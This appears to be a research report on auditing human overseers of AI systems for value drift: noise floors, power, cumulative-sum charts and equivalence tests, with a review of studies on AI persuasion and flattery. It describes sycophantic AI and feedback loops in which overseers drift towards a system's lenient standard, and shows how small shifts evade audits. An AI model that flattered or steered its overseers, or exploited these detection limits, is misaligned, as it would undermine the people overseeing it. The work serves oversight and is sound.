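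These figures imply large differences between people. When the two patients scored equally on a person's own weights, average stability was about 86%, and the standard deviation between people was √0.011 ≈ 10 points. Someone one standard deviation more stable than average would make their usual choice 96% of the time, and someone one standard deviation less stable would make it 75% of the time. If each answered the same close calls twice, the more stable person would reverse about 7% of their judgments and the less stable person about 37%. An auditor who expected 14% from everyone would suspect the less stable person in every audit and might overlook a real change in the more stable one.

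McNemar's test partly adjusts for this, because it uses the overseer's own reversals. With 200 independent judgments, a net change would have to reach 3.6 points for the steadier person and 8.4 for the less steady one to exceed the noise. For average ratings, the auditor has to measure each overseer's normal variation by repeating the audit several times before the exposure begins.

This takes more than a few sessions, because a few give a poor estimate of how much someone varies. Let *s* be the standard deviation of an overseer's session averages before the exposure. If the auditor knew the true value of *s*, the floor for the difference between two sessions would be 2.77 × *s*. When the auditor has to estimate *s* and compares a new session with the average of the earlier ones, the floor is about 5.0 × *s* after three baseline sessions, 3.0 × *s* after five and 2.4 × *s* after ten. With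 fewer than five, combining the overseer's own figure with the group's would probably be better than relying on either alone.

### The chance of detecting a real change

The floor limits false alarms, but an audit will miss a true change of exactly that size half of the time, because noise will push the observed change below the floor. The chance that a test detects a real change is called its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach 80%, the true change must exceed the floor by 0.84 standard deviations of noise, which makes it (1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 1.96 ≈ 1.4 times the floor.

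For 50 overseers rating one case, the floor is 0.46 points, but a true change must be at least 0.65 points for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The auditor would need about 530 overseers to have the same chance of detecting a change of 0.2 points, even if all the noise were private. An audit of 50 overseers that finds no change is therefore weak evidence that there was none. It makes a change of a full point very unlikely, but it would usually miss a change of 0.3 points.

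### Repeated audits

If a company audits its overseers every month and each audit has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. If the auditor also tests ten topics separately, a year without a false alarm is very unlikely.

The simplest correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With twelve audits, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.87, and the floor for 50 overseers from 0.46 to 0.67 points. When an auditor compares every later audit with the same first one, the results aren't independent, because a fluke in the first audit affects every comparison. False alarms then tend to come in runs, which can look like confirmation of drift. Averaging several audits to form the baseline reduces this risk.

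An auditor who tests several topics or cases can combine the tests into one. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, examined this approach for exam markers who rescore old work. Their combined measures produced somewhat fewer false alarms than the nominal rate and still had good power to detect drift.

### Slow drift and cumulative-sum charts

Suppose 50 overseers become more permissive by 0.1 points a month. The floor for comparing one month with the next is 0.46 points, so each comparison has only about a 7% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5% if nothing were changing. After a year the group has moved by 1.2 points, and an auditor who only compared each month with the one before may never have noticed.

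Comparing each audit with the first works much better. The expected change passes the floor in the fifth month, when it reaches 0.5 points. Because of noise, the chance of detecting it that month is only 57%, but this chance exceeds 80% in the seventh month.

The usual remedy for small or gradual changes is a cumulative-sum chart, which factories use to notice when a machine is slipping out of adjustment. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes gradual shifts as its main use. The chart adds up small deviations in the same direction instead of judging each reading alone. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets out the procedure:

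1. Express each new reading as its distance from the normal average, in standard deviations.
2. Subtract an allowance, *k*, which is usually half the size of the shift the auditor wants to catch.
3. Add the result to the running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a limit, *h*.

A second running total does the same for changes in the opposite direction. A common choice is *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

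For the average of 50 overseers, one standard deviation of noise is 1.17 ÷ √50 ≈ 0.165 points. If the normal average is well established and the drift is 0.1 points a month, the chart would develop as follows, leaving out random noise:

| Month | Change so far, in points | In standard deviations | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
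| 4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.6 |

The total passes 5 in the fifth month, no earlier than a comparison with the first audit would detect the change. But the chart raises a false alarm only about once in 465 readings, compared with once in 20 for a test at the 5% level.

The cumulative-sum chart's advantage is clearer for a small change that happens once and then stays. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares it with an ordinary control chart, which raises an alarm only when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the ordinary chart takes 44 readings on average to raise an alarm, and the cumulative-sum chart takes about 10. For a shift of three standard deviations, the ordinary chart is slightly faster (2.0 readings versus 2.6), so engineers often run both.

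With monthly audits, ten readings take most of a year. An auditor who thinks that is too slow can lower *h* and accept more false alarms. If the change is already present when monitoring begins, starting the running total at half of *h* instead of zero cuts the average delay from about 10 readings to 6. This shortens the average time between false alarms only from 465 readings to 430.

Hospitals monitor surgeons with a version of the cumulative sum for yes-or-no outcomes. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the formula, in which each outcome adds the logarithm of its probability after the change divided by its probability before. Suppose an overseer normally approves 60% of cases and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 70%. Each approval adds log(0.7 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.15, and each rejection subtracts 0.29. The total tends to fall back to zero while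 the approval rate is 60%, and slowly climbs if the rate rises to 70%. The cases must be comparable throughout, because a month of cases that are easier to approve would otherwise make the overseer seem more permissive.

Researchers have considered these methods for human judges before. Omar reports in *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings* that work on cumulative-sum charts in educational measurement goes back to at least 1999. Omar explores separate charts for the mean and the standard deviation of ratings. The standard deviation chart could reveal overseers who have become more erratic without becoming stricter or more lenient.

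A seasonal change would make the running total grow just as real drift would, so the auditor should plot the difference between the overseers' average and the comparison group's, not the overseers' average alone.

### Floors by audit size

The table below assumes that ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 and a test-retest correlation of 0.66, and that people reverse 14% of their verdicts. Each row compares two rounds of the same audit. Except in the row with a comparison group, the figures also assume that no season, news story or change of wording has shifted everyone's answers at once. An auditor should replace these inputs with values from a pilot study of the actual questions. A change that exceeds the floor may still be too small to matter.

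| Audit | Floor | True change with an 80% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 overseer, 1 case | 3.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 1 overseer, 60 cases, independent noise | 0.42 points | 0.60 points |
| 1 overseer, 60 cases, noise correlated at 0.1 | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
| The same 60 cases spread over four days in each round | 0.65 points | 0.92 points |
| 50 overseers, 1 case | 0.46 points | 0.65 points |
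| 50 overseers, 60 cases, noise correlated at 0.1 within each person | 0.16 points | 0.22 points |
| 1,000 overseers, 1 case | 0.10 points | 0.15 points |
| 1,000 overseers and a comparison group of 1,000, 1 case | 0.14 points | 0.21 points |
| 200 independent verdicts | 6% net change | 7% net change |
| 200 verdicts from 10 overseers, changes correlated at 0.1 | 9% net change | 13% net change |
| 2,000 independent verdicts | 1.6% net change | 2.3% net change |
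| 2,000 verdicts from 100 overseers, changes correlated at 0.1 | 2.8% net change | 4.0% net change |

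## How large the changes caused by AI influence are

One conversation with an AI system, or one piece of advice from it, typically moves people's ratings by between a third of a point and a point and a half on a seven-point scale. An auditor would rarely notice this in a single overseer, whose rating of a case has to move by 3.2 points to exceed the noise. For a group of 50, the threshold is about half a point, so the auditor would detect the larger effects but miss many of the smaller ones. In a group of 1,000, the auditor would detect nearly all of them. Most of the effects shrink within weeks, but none of these experiments followed people who worked with AI daily for months, as overseers do.

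The experiments used different scales, so their effects have to be converted to points on a seven-point scale to compare them with the noise floors. The floors assume that ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, so an effect of 0.5 standard deviations corresponds to 1 point. Where only the length of the scale is known, a seven-point scale spans six points, so 10 points out of 100 correspond to 0.6 points.

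### Moral advice

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed people one of these answers before asking them about either the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley problem. People found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading advice in favour of it, and in the footbridge case the majority sided with whichever advice they had read. If the groups were of similar size, the reported test statistics imply that opposite advice produced a gap of very roughly 30 percentage points in the switch case and 40 in the footbridge case.

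Those gaps probably overstate the effect on a casual reader. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the advice and the adviser. The study also had no group without advice, so each gap combines the effect of advice in one direction with the effect of advice in the other.

Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments people said they would have made without it still depended on which advice they had read. An auditor therefore can't find this kind of influence by asking overseers whether AI has changed their minds.

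Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, tested 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. The advice had less effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 when someone online would pay $300. In one experiment, 490 people gave ratings on a 100-point slider, read a chatbot's advice and rated again. Advice to take the selfish option moved ratings about 18 points towards it, or 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. Advice to take the generous option moved them 6 to 11 points the other way. Ordinary variation can't explain these opposite shifts.

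A further experiment with 663 people tested why the advice worked. Selfish advice moved ratings by about 8 points (0.5 on a seven-point scale), and it worked just as well when the chatbot restated the dilemma instead of giving reasons. When the chatbot gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, ratings moved 7 points away from its recommendation. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept a recommendation as long as nothing about it looks obviously wrong. This should worry anyone who relies on overseers, because a chatbot can change their answers without a persuasive argument.

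An AI system can also change many answers without moving the group far in either direction. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people about the switch and footbridge trolley cases, then showed each person a ChatGPT argument against their answer. 32% reversed their judgment in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case. People who can't abstain normally contradict themselves about one time in five on hard cases over a week. The rate of reversals without the argument should have been lower in this study, because participants answered twice in one sitting and the experimenter reminded them of their first answer, but we can't tell how much lower without a control group.

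The net change was smaller than the number of reversals because the arguments pushed people both ways. In the switch case, about 65% had approved of the sacrifice at first. If both sides reversed equally often, the net change was about 9 percentage points in that case and about 17 in the footbridge case. It would have been zero in a group that was evenly split at the start. An auditor who tracked only net change could therefore miss a chatbot that argues against every user's opinion.

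Tamura and colleagues found that people who considered a case difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment. Trust in AI made no significant difference, so an auditor can't assume that overseers who are sceptical of AI are safe from its influence.

### Persuasive conversations and how long their effects last

Studies of political persuasion have the largest samples. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 issues with a chatbot. Conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them lasted about nine minutes on average and moved their opinions by about 10 points out of 100, compared with 7 for a written message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained. On a seven-point scale, this is a change of 0.6 points that shrinks to about 0.23.

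Other effects faded faster. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested whether five minutes with a chatbot could make people feel warmer towards the other political party. Compared with a chat about cats and dogs, the conversation raised warmth by 0.46 standard deviations (0.9 points) immediately, but by only 0.15 (0.3 points) a week later. The remaining effect was strongest among the most extreme partisans.

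Some of the effect can last much longer, though. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) recontacted 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after a conversation. The AI's effect on their attitudes had shrunk substantially but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not detectable. In a separate study of charitable giving, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

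The best-known lasting effect is on beliefs about facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% and was still that much lower two months later. For someone who started at 80 out of 100, that is a fall of 16 points, or about 1 point on a seven-point scale. Changes in moral views may not last as long. Someone who learns that the evidence for a conspiracy is false has little reason to believe in it again, but someone who changes their mind about a moral dilemma may change it back because there are still good reasons on both sides.

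Dialogue with an AI also had a lasting effect on how people see themselves. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether such a dialogue would make people more willing to admit they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, it raised scores by 0.41 standard deviations relative to a control group, and the difference was the same 14 days later.

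In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured moral judgments directly. They instructed one chatbot to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The researchers used these answers to calculate separate scores for adherence to moral rules and concern with consequences.

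| | Gap between the groups right after the discussions | Gap two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adherence to rules | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 |
| Concern with consequences | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 |

The gaps that remained correspond to about 1.1 and 1.5 points, and they are between people who had received opposite influences. A second experiment, with 274 people, included a group that never used a chatbot. Compared with that group, the rule-based chatbot raised adherence to rules by 0.77 standard deviations and the other chatbot raised concern with consequences by 0.67, both measured immediately afterward.

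Participants had discussed the same dilemmas they were later tested on, so some may have remembered a conclusion without changing how they think about morality. To address this, Lyu and colleagues also asked about 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as compulsory organ donation. In their analysis, people who had become more attached to rules supported most of these policies less, by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. This estimate covers only the part of the chatbot's effect that came from changing people's rules scores, so its total effect on support could be larger or smaller.

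### A lasting change that ordinary variation could produce

The two-week result from Teng and colleagues looks weaker when compared with how much ratings change on their own. The ratings that the chatbot had pushed towards leniency fell by 0.7 points on a nine-point scale, but high ratings tend to fall anyway. If the test-retest correlation was 0.66, as it was for sacrificial dilemmas, ratings that start at 7.5 in a group that averages about 6 should fall by 0.34 × 1.5 ≈ 0.5 points without any influence, which is most of the observed fall.

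The control cases followed this pattern. When Teng and colleagues looked only at those first rated above the midpoint, the ratings had also fallen significantly by the follow-up. The researchers argue that the persuasion lasted because ratings of the persuaded cases held steady between the conversation and the follow-up while the control ratings fell. But that would mean the gap between the two was narrowing.

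The immediate effect is more convincing, because similar control ratings did not change within the session. The push towards leniency lowered ratings by about 0.47 points more than the control conversations did, equivalent to 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. The push towards strictness had a larger effect, but it involved only 26 people. It raised ratings from 3.2 to 4.4, equivalent to about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale.

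The influence was also mostly limited to the question that the chatbot had discussed. Participants rated both how immoral each act was and how much punishment the person deserved, and the punishment ratings changed much less consistently. An auditor who asked only about punishment might have missed the influence.

### Influence that nobody intended

Most AI systems that overseers work with are not trying to change their values, but the systems' suggestions can still do so. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards moved towards that side. Teng and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and others in which biased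 writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after an explicit warning. An overseer who drafts evaluation reports with AI help could be influenced in a similar way.

Flattery can have a larger effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared flattering and non-flattering AI responses to people in a conflict with another person. Flattery raised their conviction that they were in the right by 2.1 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.4 points. Even if both scales had only seven points, neither change would reach the 3.2 points that an auditor needs to see in one person. These people were judging their own behaviour, and an overseer who judges an AI system's behaviour may have less to gain from being told they are right.

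A third way AI can influence overseers is by changing their own judgments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. AI systems amplified biases in human judgments, and people who then interacted with those systems became more biased themselves. Their bias increased more than it did when people interacted with other people, and they were often unaware of the increase.

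Suppose overseers are slightly too lenient about privacy, and developers train a system on their judgments. The system becomes more lenient than the overseers, and after working with it for a while, they move closer to its standard. Developers then train the next system on the overseers' new judgments. A company that measured success by how often overseers agree with the system would see agreement rise and might take this as a good sign. An auditor would be more likely to notice the drift by comparing the overseers' answers with their own earlier ones.

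### Repeated use over several weeks

The closest evidence to an overseer's situation comes from four-week studies, and it concerns facts more than values. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people repeatedly used a chatbot to help them tell true information from false. Their accuracy improved while they had its help. But when they judged new items without help later in the same session, their accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points each week, compared with 3.5 points a week at the start of a session, before any help.

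The researchers suggest that people had temporarily come to depend on the chatbot, or were tired, and that they partly recovered between sessions. If moral judgment works similarly, an auditor who questions overseers right after an AI-assisted shift would get different results from one who questions them the next morning, because the earlier answers would reflect a temporary effect as well as any lasting one.

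*Talk2AI* (2026) describes a data set that could show whether persuasion builds up. Each participant discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with the same AI model over four weeks. The researchers recorded more than 30,000 conversational turns and measured persuasion after each session. Because of the topics, the data will be more useful for studying opinions and feelings than moral standards.

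Four weeks is also short compared with the time people spend in a job. Fisher, a researcher interviewed in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, found that a few exchanges with a politically biased chatbot shifted people's opinions. The experiment measured only immediate effects, and Fisher asked what years of interaction would do.

### Which audits would detect these effects

The table below gives the chance that an auditor would detect each effect if every overseer rated one case before and after the same influence. It uses the same assumptions about noise as the floors. The third column shows how much the share of approvals would change on a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly.

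| Influence | Change in points | Net change | 1 overseer | 50 overseers | 1,000 overseers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political conversation, a month later | 0.23 | 5% | 3% | 17% | 99% |
| Chat about the other party, a week later | 0.30 | 6% | 4% | 25% | Over 99% |
| Push towards moral leniency, immediately | 0.35 | 7% | 4% | 32% | Over 99% |
| Selfish advice on an everyday dilemma, immediately | 0.50 | 10% | 5% | 57% | Over 99% |
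| Political conversation, immediately | 0.60 | 12% | 6% | 73% | Over 99% |
| Dialogue about intellectual humility, two weeks later | 0.82 | 16% | 7% | 94% | Over 99% |
| Rule-based instead of consequence-based chatbot, two weeks later | 1.1 | 21% | 9% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Flattery, if the scale had seven points | 2.1 | 40% | 25% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

An overseer whom nobody has influenced has a 2.5% chance of crossing the floor in a given direction, so the 3% to 9% figures for one overseer are barely better than chance. Even the effect of flattery would usually go unnoticed in one person, but it would be unmistakable in a group of 50.

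Asking one overseer about more cases helps only to a limited extent, partly because the noise in their ratings can be correlated between cases. Suppose advice moved an overseer's ratings of all 60 cases in an audit by half a point. With a noise correlation of 0.1 between cases, the auditor would detect the change 14% of the time, or 33% if the overseer judged the cases over four days in each round. Most of these experiments also tested influence on a particular subject. A conversation about privacy might move only the few privacy cases in the audit, and the other answers would dilute the change in the average.

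The figures for 1,000 overseers are too optimistic because they leave out the noise from the comparison group that the auditor would also need. With 1,000 people in each group, the chance of detecting the political effect that remains after a month falls from 99% to 88%.

The table also assumes that the influence pushes everyone in the same direction. This is plausible if all the overseers use the same system and it has a consistent slant. If they use different systems, or if the system adapts to each person as flattering chatbots do, the changes may largely cancel out.

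### Do short experiments overstate or understate the influence?

These experiments probably overstate how much AI influence would change overseers' judgments. Researchers usually measure the effect within minutes, and the political and partisan effects shrank by about 60% to 70% within a month. In many experiments, researchers also told the chatbot to change people's minds, which a company would not normally do with a system that its overseers evaluate.

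A changed rating may not lead to a changed decision. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and found no correlation between how much they changed attitudes and how much they changed behaviour. In a second study, conversations packed with information about an issue were among the most effective at changing attitudes and the least effective at getting people to act. Overseers might therefore give different answers to an audit but go on approving the same actions, or they might change what they approve without this showing in their answers.

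The opposite objection is that an overseer has far more than one conversation. How much this matters depends on how quickly each effect fades. If 40% of the 0.6-point political effect were left after a month, and the effects simply added up, the change from one such conversation a month would level off at about 0.4 points, measured just before the next conversation. With one a week and the same steady rate of fading, it would level off at about 2.5 points. But if two-thirds of the effect disappeared within a week, as in the experiment on partisan warmth, weekly conversations would produce a change of only about 0.3 points.

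Nobody has shown that the effects accumulate across conversations. Later conversations would repeat many of the same arguments, so each would probably have a smaller effect than the one before. But most of these experiments used GPT-4o or models of a similar age, and newer models may be more persuasive. An overseer may also spend whole days with a system rather than nine minutes a week.

There is enough evidence that the effect of one conversation fades that a single conversation should not worry an auditor much. The effect of months of work is still unknown, and estimates of 0.3 and 2.5 points are both compatible with the evidence. Even a 2.5-point change would be too small to detect in one overseer's judgment of one case. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point change, an auditor needs about 240 overseers without a comparison group, or about 470 plus a comparison group of the same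 size.

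## When a change above the noise counts as value drift

A change larger than the noise may still be too small to affect many decisions, and a large change may have a good reason. Before reporting value drift, an auditor has to decide how much change would matter, then show that the change lasted, came from exposure to AI, and did not rest on reasons the overseer would endorse. The auditor can settle most of this with data, but has no neutral way to decide which reasons are good enough.

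### Detectable and important changes

Doctors have a similar problem with questionnaires about pain and disability. *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* (De Vet, Terwee and colleagues, 2006) separates the smallest detectable change, also called the minimally detectable change, from the minimally important change, the smallest that patients, clinicians or others consider important. *Determining the clinical importance of treatment benefits* illustrates the difference with a pain scale on which a change of 20 units is detectable, but patients care only about changes of at least 30. A patient whose score falls by 25 on this scale has probably changed, but by less than patients care about.

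Researchers can calculate the detectable change from the noise alone, but to find the important change they need an outside standard, called an anchor. For example, they might ask patients whether they feel better, then check how much the scores changed among those who said "slightly better". According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients who mark their back pain on a 100-millimetre line begin to say "slightly better" instead of "equal" at a difference of about 9 millimetres.

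The threshold for an important change depends heavily on the anchor. De Vet and colleagues report thresholds of about one standard error of measurement in studies where a slight improvement was enough, and about 2.5 standard errors where the improvement had to be moderate or large. Clinicians and patients can also disagree about which changes are important. The threshold also depends on the direction of change. On one questionnaire, the scores of cancer patients who said they felt worse had changed considerably more than the scores of those who reported a comparable improvement.

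A questionnaire is too imprecise if it can't detect the smallest change that matters. This is usually true for a single overseer, whose rating of one case must move by 3.2 points to exceed the noise, while a much smaller shift could change many verdicts.

### Setting the limit by consequences

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, uses the term "smallest effect size of interest" for the smallest effect worth knowing about. In an audit, the natural way to set this limit is by the number of decisions that would change.

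Suppose a company's overseers handle 50,000 requests a month, of which 5,000 are close calls that divide them about evenly. If everyone became 0.3 points more lenient on a seven-point scale, about 6% of the close calls, or 300 requests a month, would come out differently. Clear cases would hardly be affected. If the company can tolerate only 100 changed decisions a month, the limit is 2% of close calls, or about 0.1 points. For small changes, the conversion is:

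share of close calls that change ≈ 0.4 × change in points ÷ standard deviation of ratings

The standard deviation here is again 2 points. The formula assumes that ratings are roughly normally distributed and that people approve of whatever they rate on the favourable side of the midpoint. Real overseers may use a different cutoff, so it would be better to run a pilot in which they rate each case and also say whether they approve of it.

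Counting decisions gives them all equal weight, but 300 extra approvals of routine file deletions may do less harm than one wrongly approved release, so the auditor could set a separate limit for each kind of decision. If developers train a system on the verdicts, a small shift may affect everyone who uses it, which is a reason for a stricter limit. The limit can also differ by direction. A company might accept overseers becoming 0.3 points stricter but only 0.1 points more lenient.

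The company shouldn't set the limit alone, because it may benefit from quick approvals. Whoever sets it should do so before seeing any results, as exam boards do when they set limits for their markers.

Researchers often don't know of any consequences they could use to set a limit. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, which covers 43 countries, reports no substantive basis for a limit and uses 0.10 standard deviations. On the scale used here, that is 0.2 points, or about 4% of close calls. An auditor could adopt the same convention, but would have no particular reason to think that 4% is acceptable.

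### Showing that drift is small

Lakens points out that psychologists often take a non-significant result to mean there was no effect. An auditor could make the same mistake. No test can show that a change is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a stated limit.

The usual method is two one-sided tests. The auditor tests the hypothesis that overseers have become more lenient by at least the limit, then the hypothesis that they have become stricter by at least the limit. Rejecting both at the 5% level lets the auditor conclude that any change is smaller than the limit. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate on its own side.

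Lakens gives the example of a small study in which people exposed to organic food judged moral offences much more harshly than a control group. In a larger replication, the averages on a seven-point scale were 5.22 for the organic food group and 5.25 for the control group. Both one-sided tests were significant with a limit of 0.384 points, so the replicators could rule out an effect that large. But they had based the limit on the size of the original study, not on how large a difference in harshness would matter.

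The table below shows how an auditor could combine an equivalence test with an ordinary test for change. It assumes that the limit is 0.3 points, each overseer rates one case twice, and the noise is the same as in the earlier calculations.

| Overseers | Observed change | 90% interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | No change detected, and any change is below the limit |
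| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.24 | A real change, but below the limit |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 | A real change that may or may not exceed the limit |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.49 | A real change above the limit |
| 50 | 0.10 | −0.28 to 0.48 | Undetermined |

Without an equivalence test, the auditor might report both the first and last rows as "no significant change". But the first row is good evidence that overseers' judgments are steady, while the last is compatible with a shift of nearly half a point.

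If there is really no change, the number of overseers needed for an 80% chance of showing this is:

number of overseers ≈ 8.6 × (noise in one person's change ÷ limit)²

The noise in one person's change is 1.65 points, so the auditor needs about 260 overseers for a limit of 0.3 points and about 2,330 for a limit of 0.1. With a comparison group, each group must be twice that size. Asking each overseer about more cases reduces the number of overseers needed. If 50 overseers each rated 60 cases and the noise correlated at 0.1 between cases, the auditor could establish a limit of about 0.23 points, or 0.33 with a comparison group of 50.

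A comparison group is worth having even when the auditor expects no drift. If a season or a news story made everyone 0.2 points stricter while exposure to AI made overseers 0.2 points more lenient, the effects would cancel out and the overseers would seem unchanged.

### From a change to value drift

When a change does exceed the limit, the auditor can argue for value drift as follows:

1. The change exceeds the noise floor.
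2. It does not come from altered questions or from practice.
3. It lasts.
4. Comparable people without the exposure did not change in the same way.
5. It does not rest on reasons the overseer would endorse on reflection.
6. So the overseer's values have drifted.

The evidence for premise 1 is a pilot in which uninfluenced people answer the same questions over the same period as the overseers. In a large enough audit, however, almost any change exceeds the floor, including one too small to affect more than a few decisions. The auditor should therefore also check that the whole 90% interval lies beyond the limit, as it does in the row with a change of 0.40.

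For premise 2, the auditor can use an identical form each time and give overseers practice cases before the first round. But the same words can come to mean something different to the person answering. Researchers who study patients call this response shift. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* describes a patient who rated his pain 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thought the 8 should have been a 6, so by his new standard the pain had fallen by one point, not three. Similarly, an overseer who has seen much worse outputs since the first round might lower a case's harmfulness rating from 5 to 3 without caring any less about harm.

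The patient's change is called recalibration. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* lists two other forms: reprioritization, in which the parts of a concept change in relative importance, and reconceptualization, in which the concept changes meaning. In an audit, recalibration would be a false alarm, but reprioritization could be what the auditor is looking for, as when an overseer starts to give privacy less weight than convenience.

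Medical researchers sometimes check for recalibration with a then-test, in which people rate their earlier state again by their present standard. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the idea to a 1979 study of a programme meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. The researchers suspected that it had changed what participants counted as dogmatic.

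A then-test won't help much in an audit, because overseers already rate January's case by today's standard in the next round. Instead, the auditor can ask overseers to approve or reject each case as well as rate it. If the ratings fall but the verdicts stay the same, overseers are probably using the scale differently.

The audit itself may also change the people who take it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on decades of research on choice to argue that asking people about their preferences helps form them. The comparison group should therefore take every audit that the overseers take.

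Later rounds can support premise 3, especially if overseers answer after a break from the AI system. But an overseer who would return to their old view after two weeks away might never take that long a break. Strictly speaking, this change isn't lasting, but it affects every verdict the overseer gives in the meantime, and developers may train on those verdicts. The auditor should report it as a continuing influence, and the company has much the same reason to act as it would for a lasting change.

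Premise 4 is about what would have happened without AI. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the same comparison to define influence. An AI system influences someone's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would have without it. Nobody can observe the same overseer both with and without the system, so the comparison group has to be used to estimate what would have happened without it. Random assignment would give the best evidence. For instance, a company introducing a new AI tool could give it to a randomly chosen half of its overseers six months before the rest.

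Even then, the two groups may talk to each other, and people in the comparison group may use chatbots at home. If AI moves both groups, subtracting one change from the other removes part of the effect the auditor is trying to measure. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to establish what would happen without the system.

For premise 5, the auditor can show overseers their old and new answers, explain what is known about what caused the change, let them hear the best case for each view, and then ask which answer they stand by. Their choice is fairly weak evidence, because people are often wrong about what influenced them, as in the trolley experiment with ChatGPT's advice. A deeper objection is that overseers who have changed will judge the change by their new values, and may endorse it for that reason alone.

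The argument also has a gap, because a change that rests on a false belief can satisfy all five premises. For example, an overseer might approve clearing a forest because an AI system has convinced them that it is scrub. They wouldn't endorse that reason if they knew it was false, but they care about forests as much as before. The auditor should correct any false beliefs and ask again before concluding that values have changed.

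### Hard cases

Learning a fact can change verdicts too. Suppose an overseer used to approve requests to share anonymised usage logs, then learned that outsiders can often identify people from them, and now rejects these requests. The change is large and lasting, and if the overseer learned the fact from an AI system, the comparison group may not show the same change. It isn't value drift, because the overseer has a good reason for the change and would endorse it. Carroll and colleagues also think a change due only to new beliefs about the world should generally not count as a change in preferences, though they consider the two very hard to separate. The auditor can try to separate them by telling the comparison group the same fact. If the group's verdicts change as much as the overseer's did, the fact is enough to explain the overseer's change.

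An overseer who has grown more lenient after seeing thousands of harmless outputs is harder to classify. They may have learned that harm is rare, recalibrated the scale, or come to care less about harm. To find out which, the auditor can use cases that state the outcome. If a case states that an AI system revealed a patient's diagnosis to their employer, how often this happens no longer matters, so an overseer who has only changed their expectations should judge the case as severely as before. If the overseer now approves of what the system did, neither changed expectations nor a recalibrated scale explains the approval well, and value drift becomes more likely.

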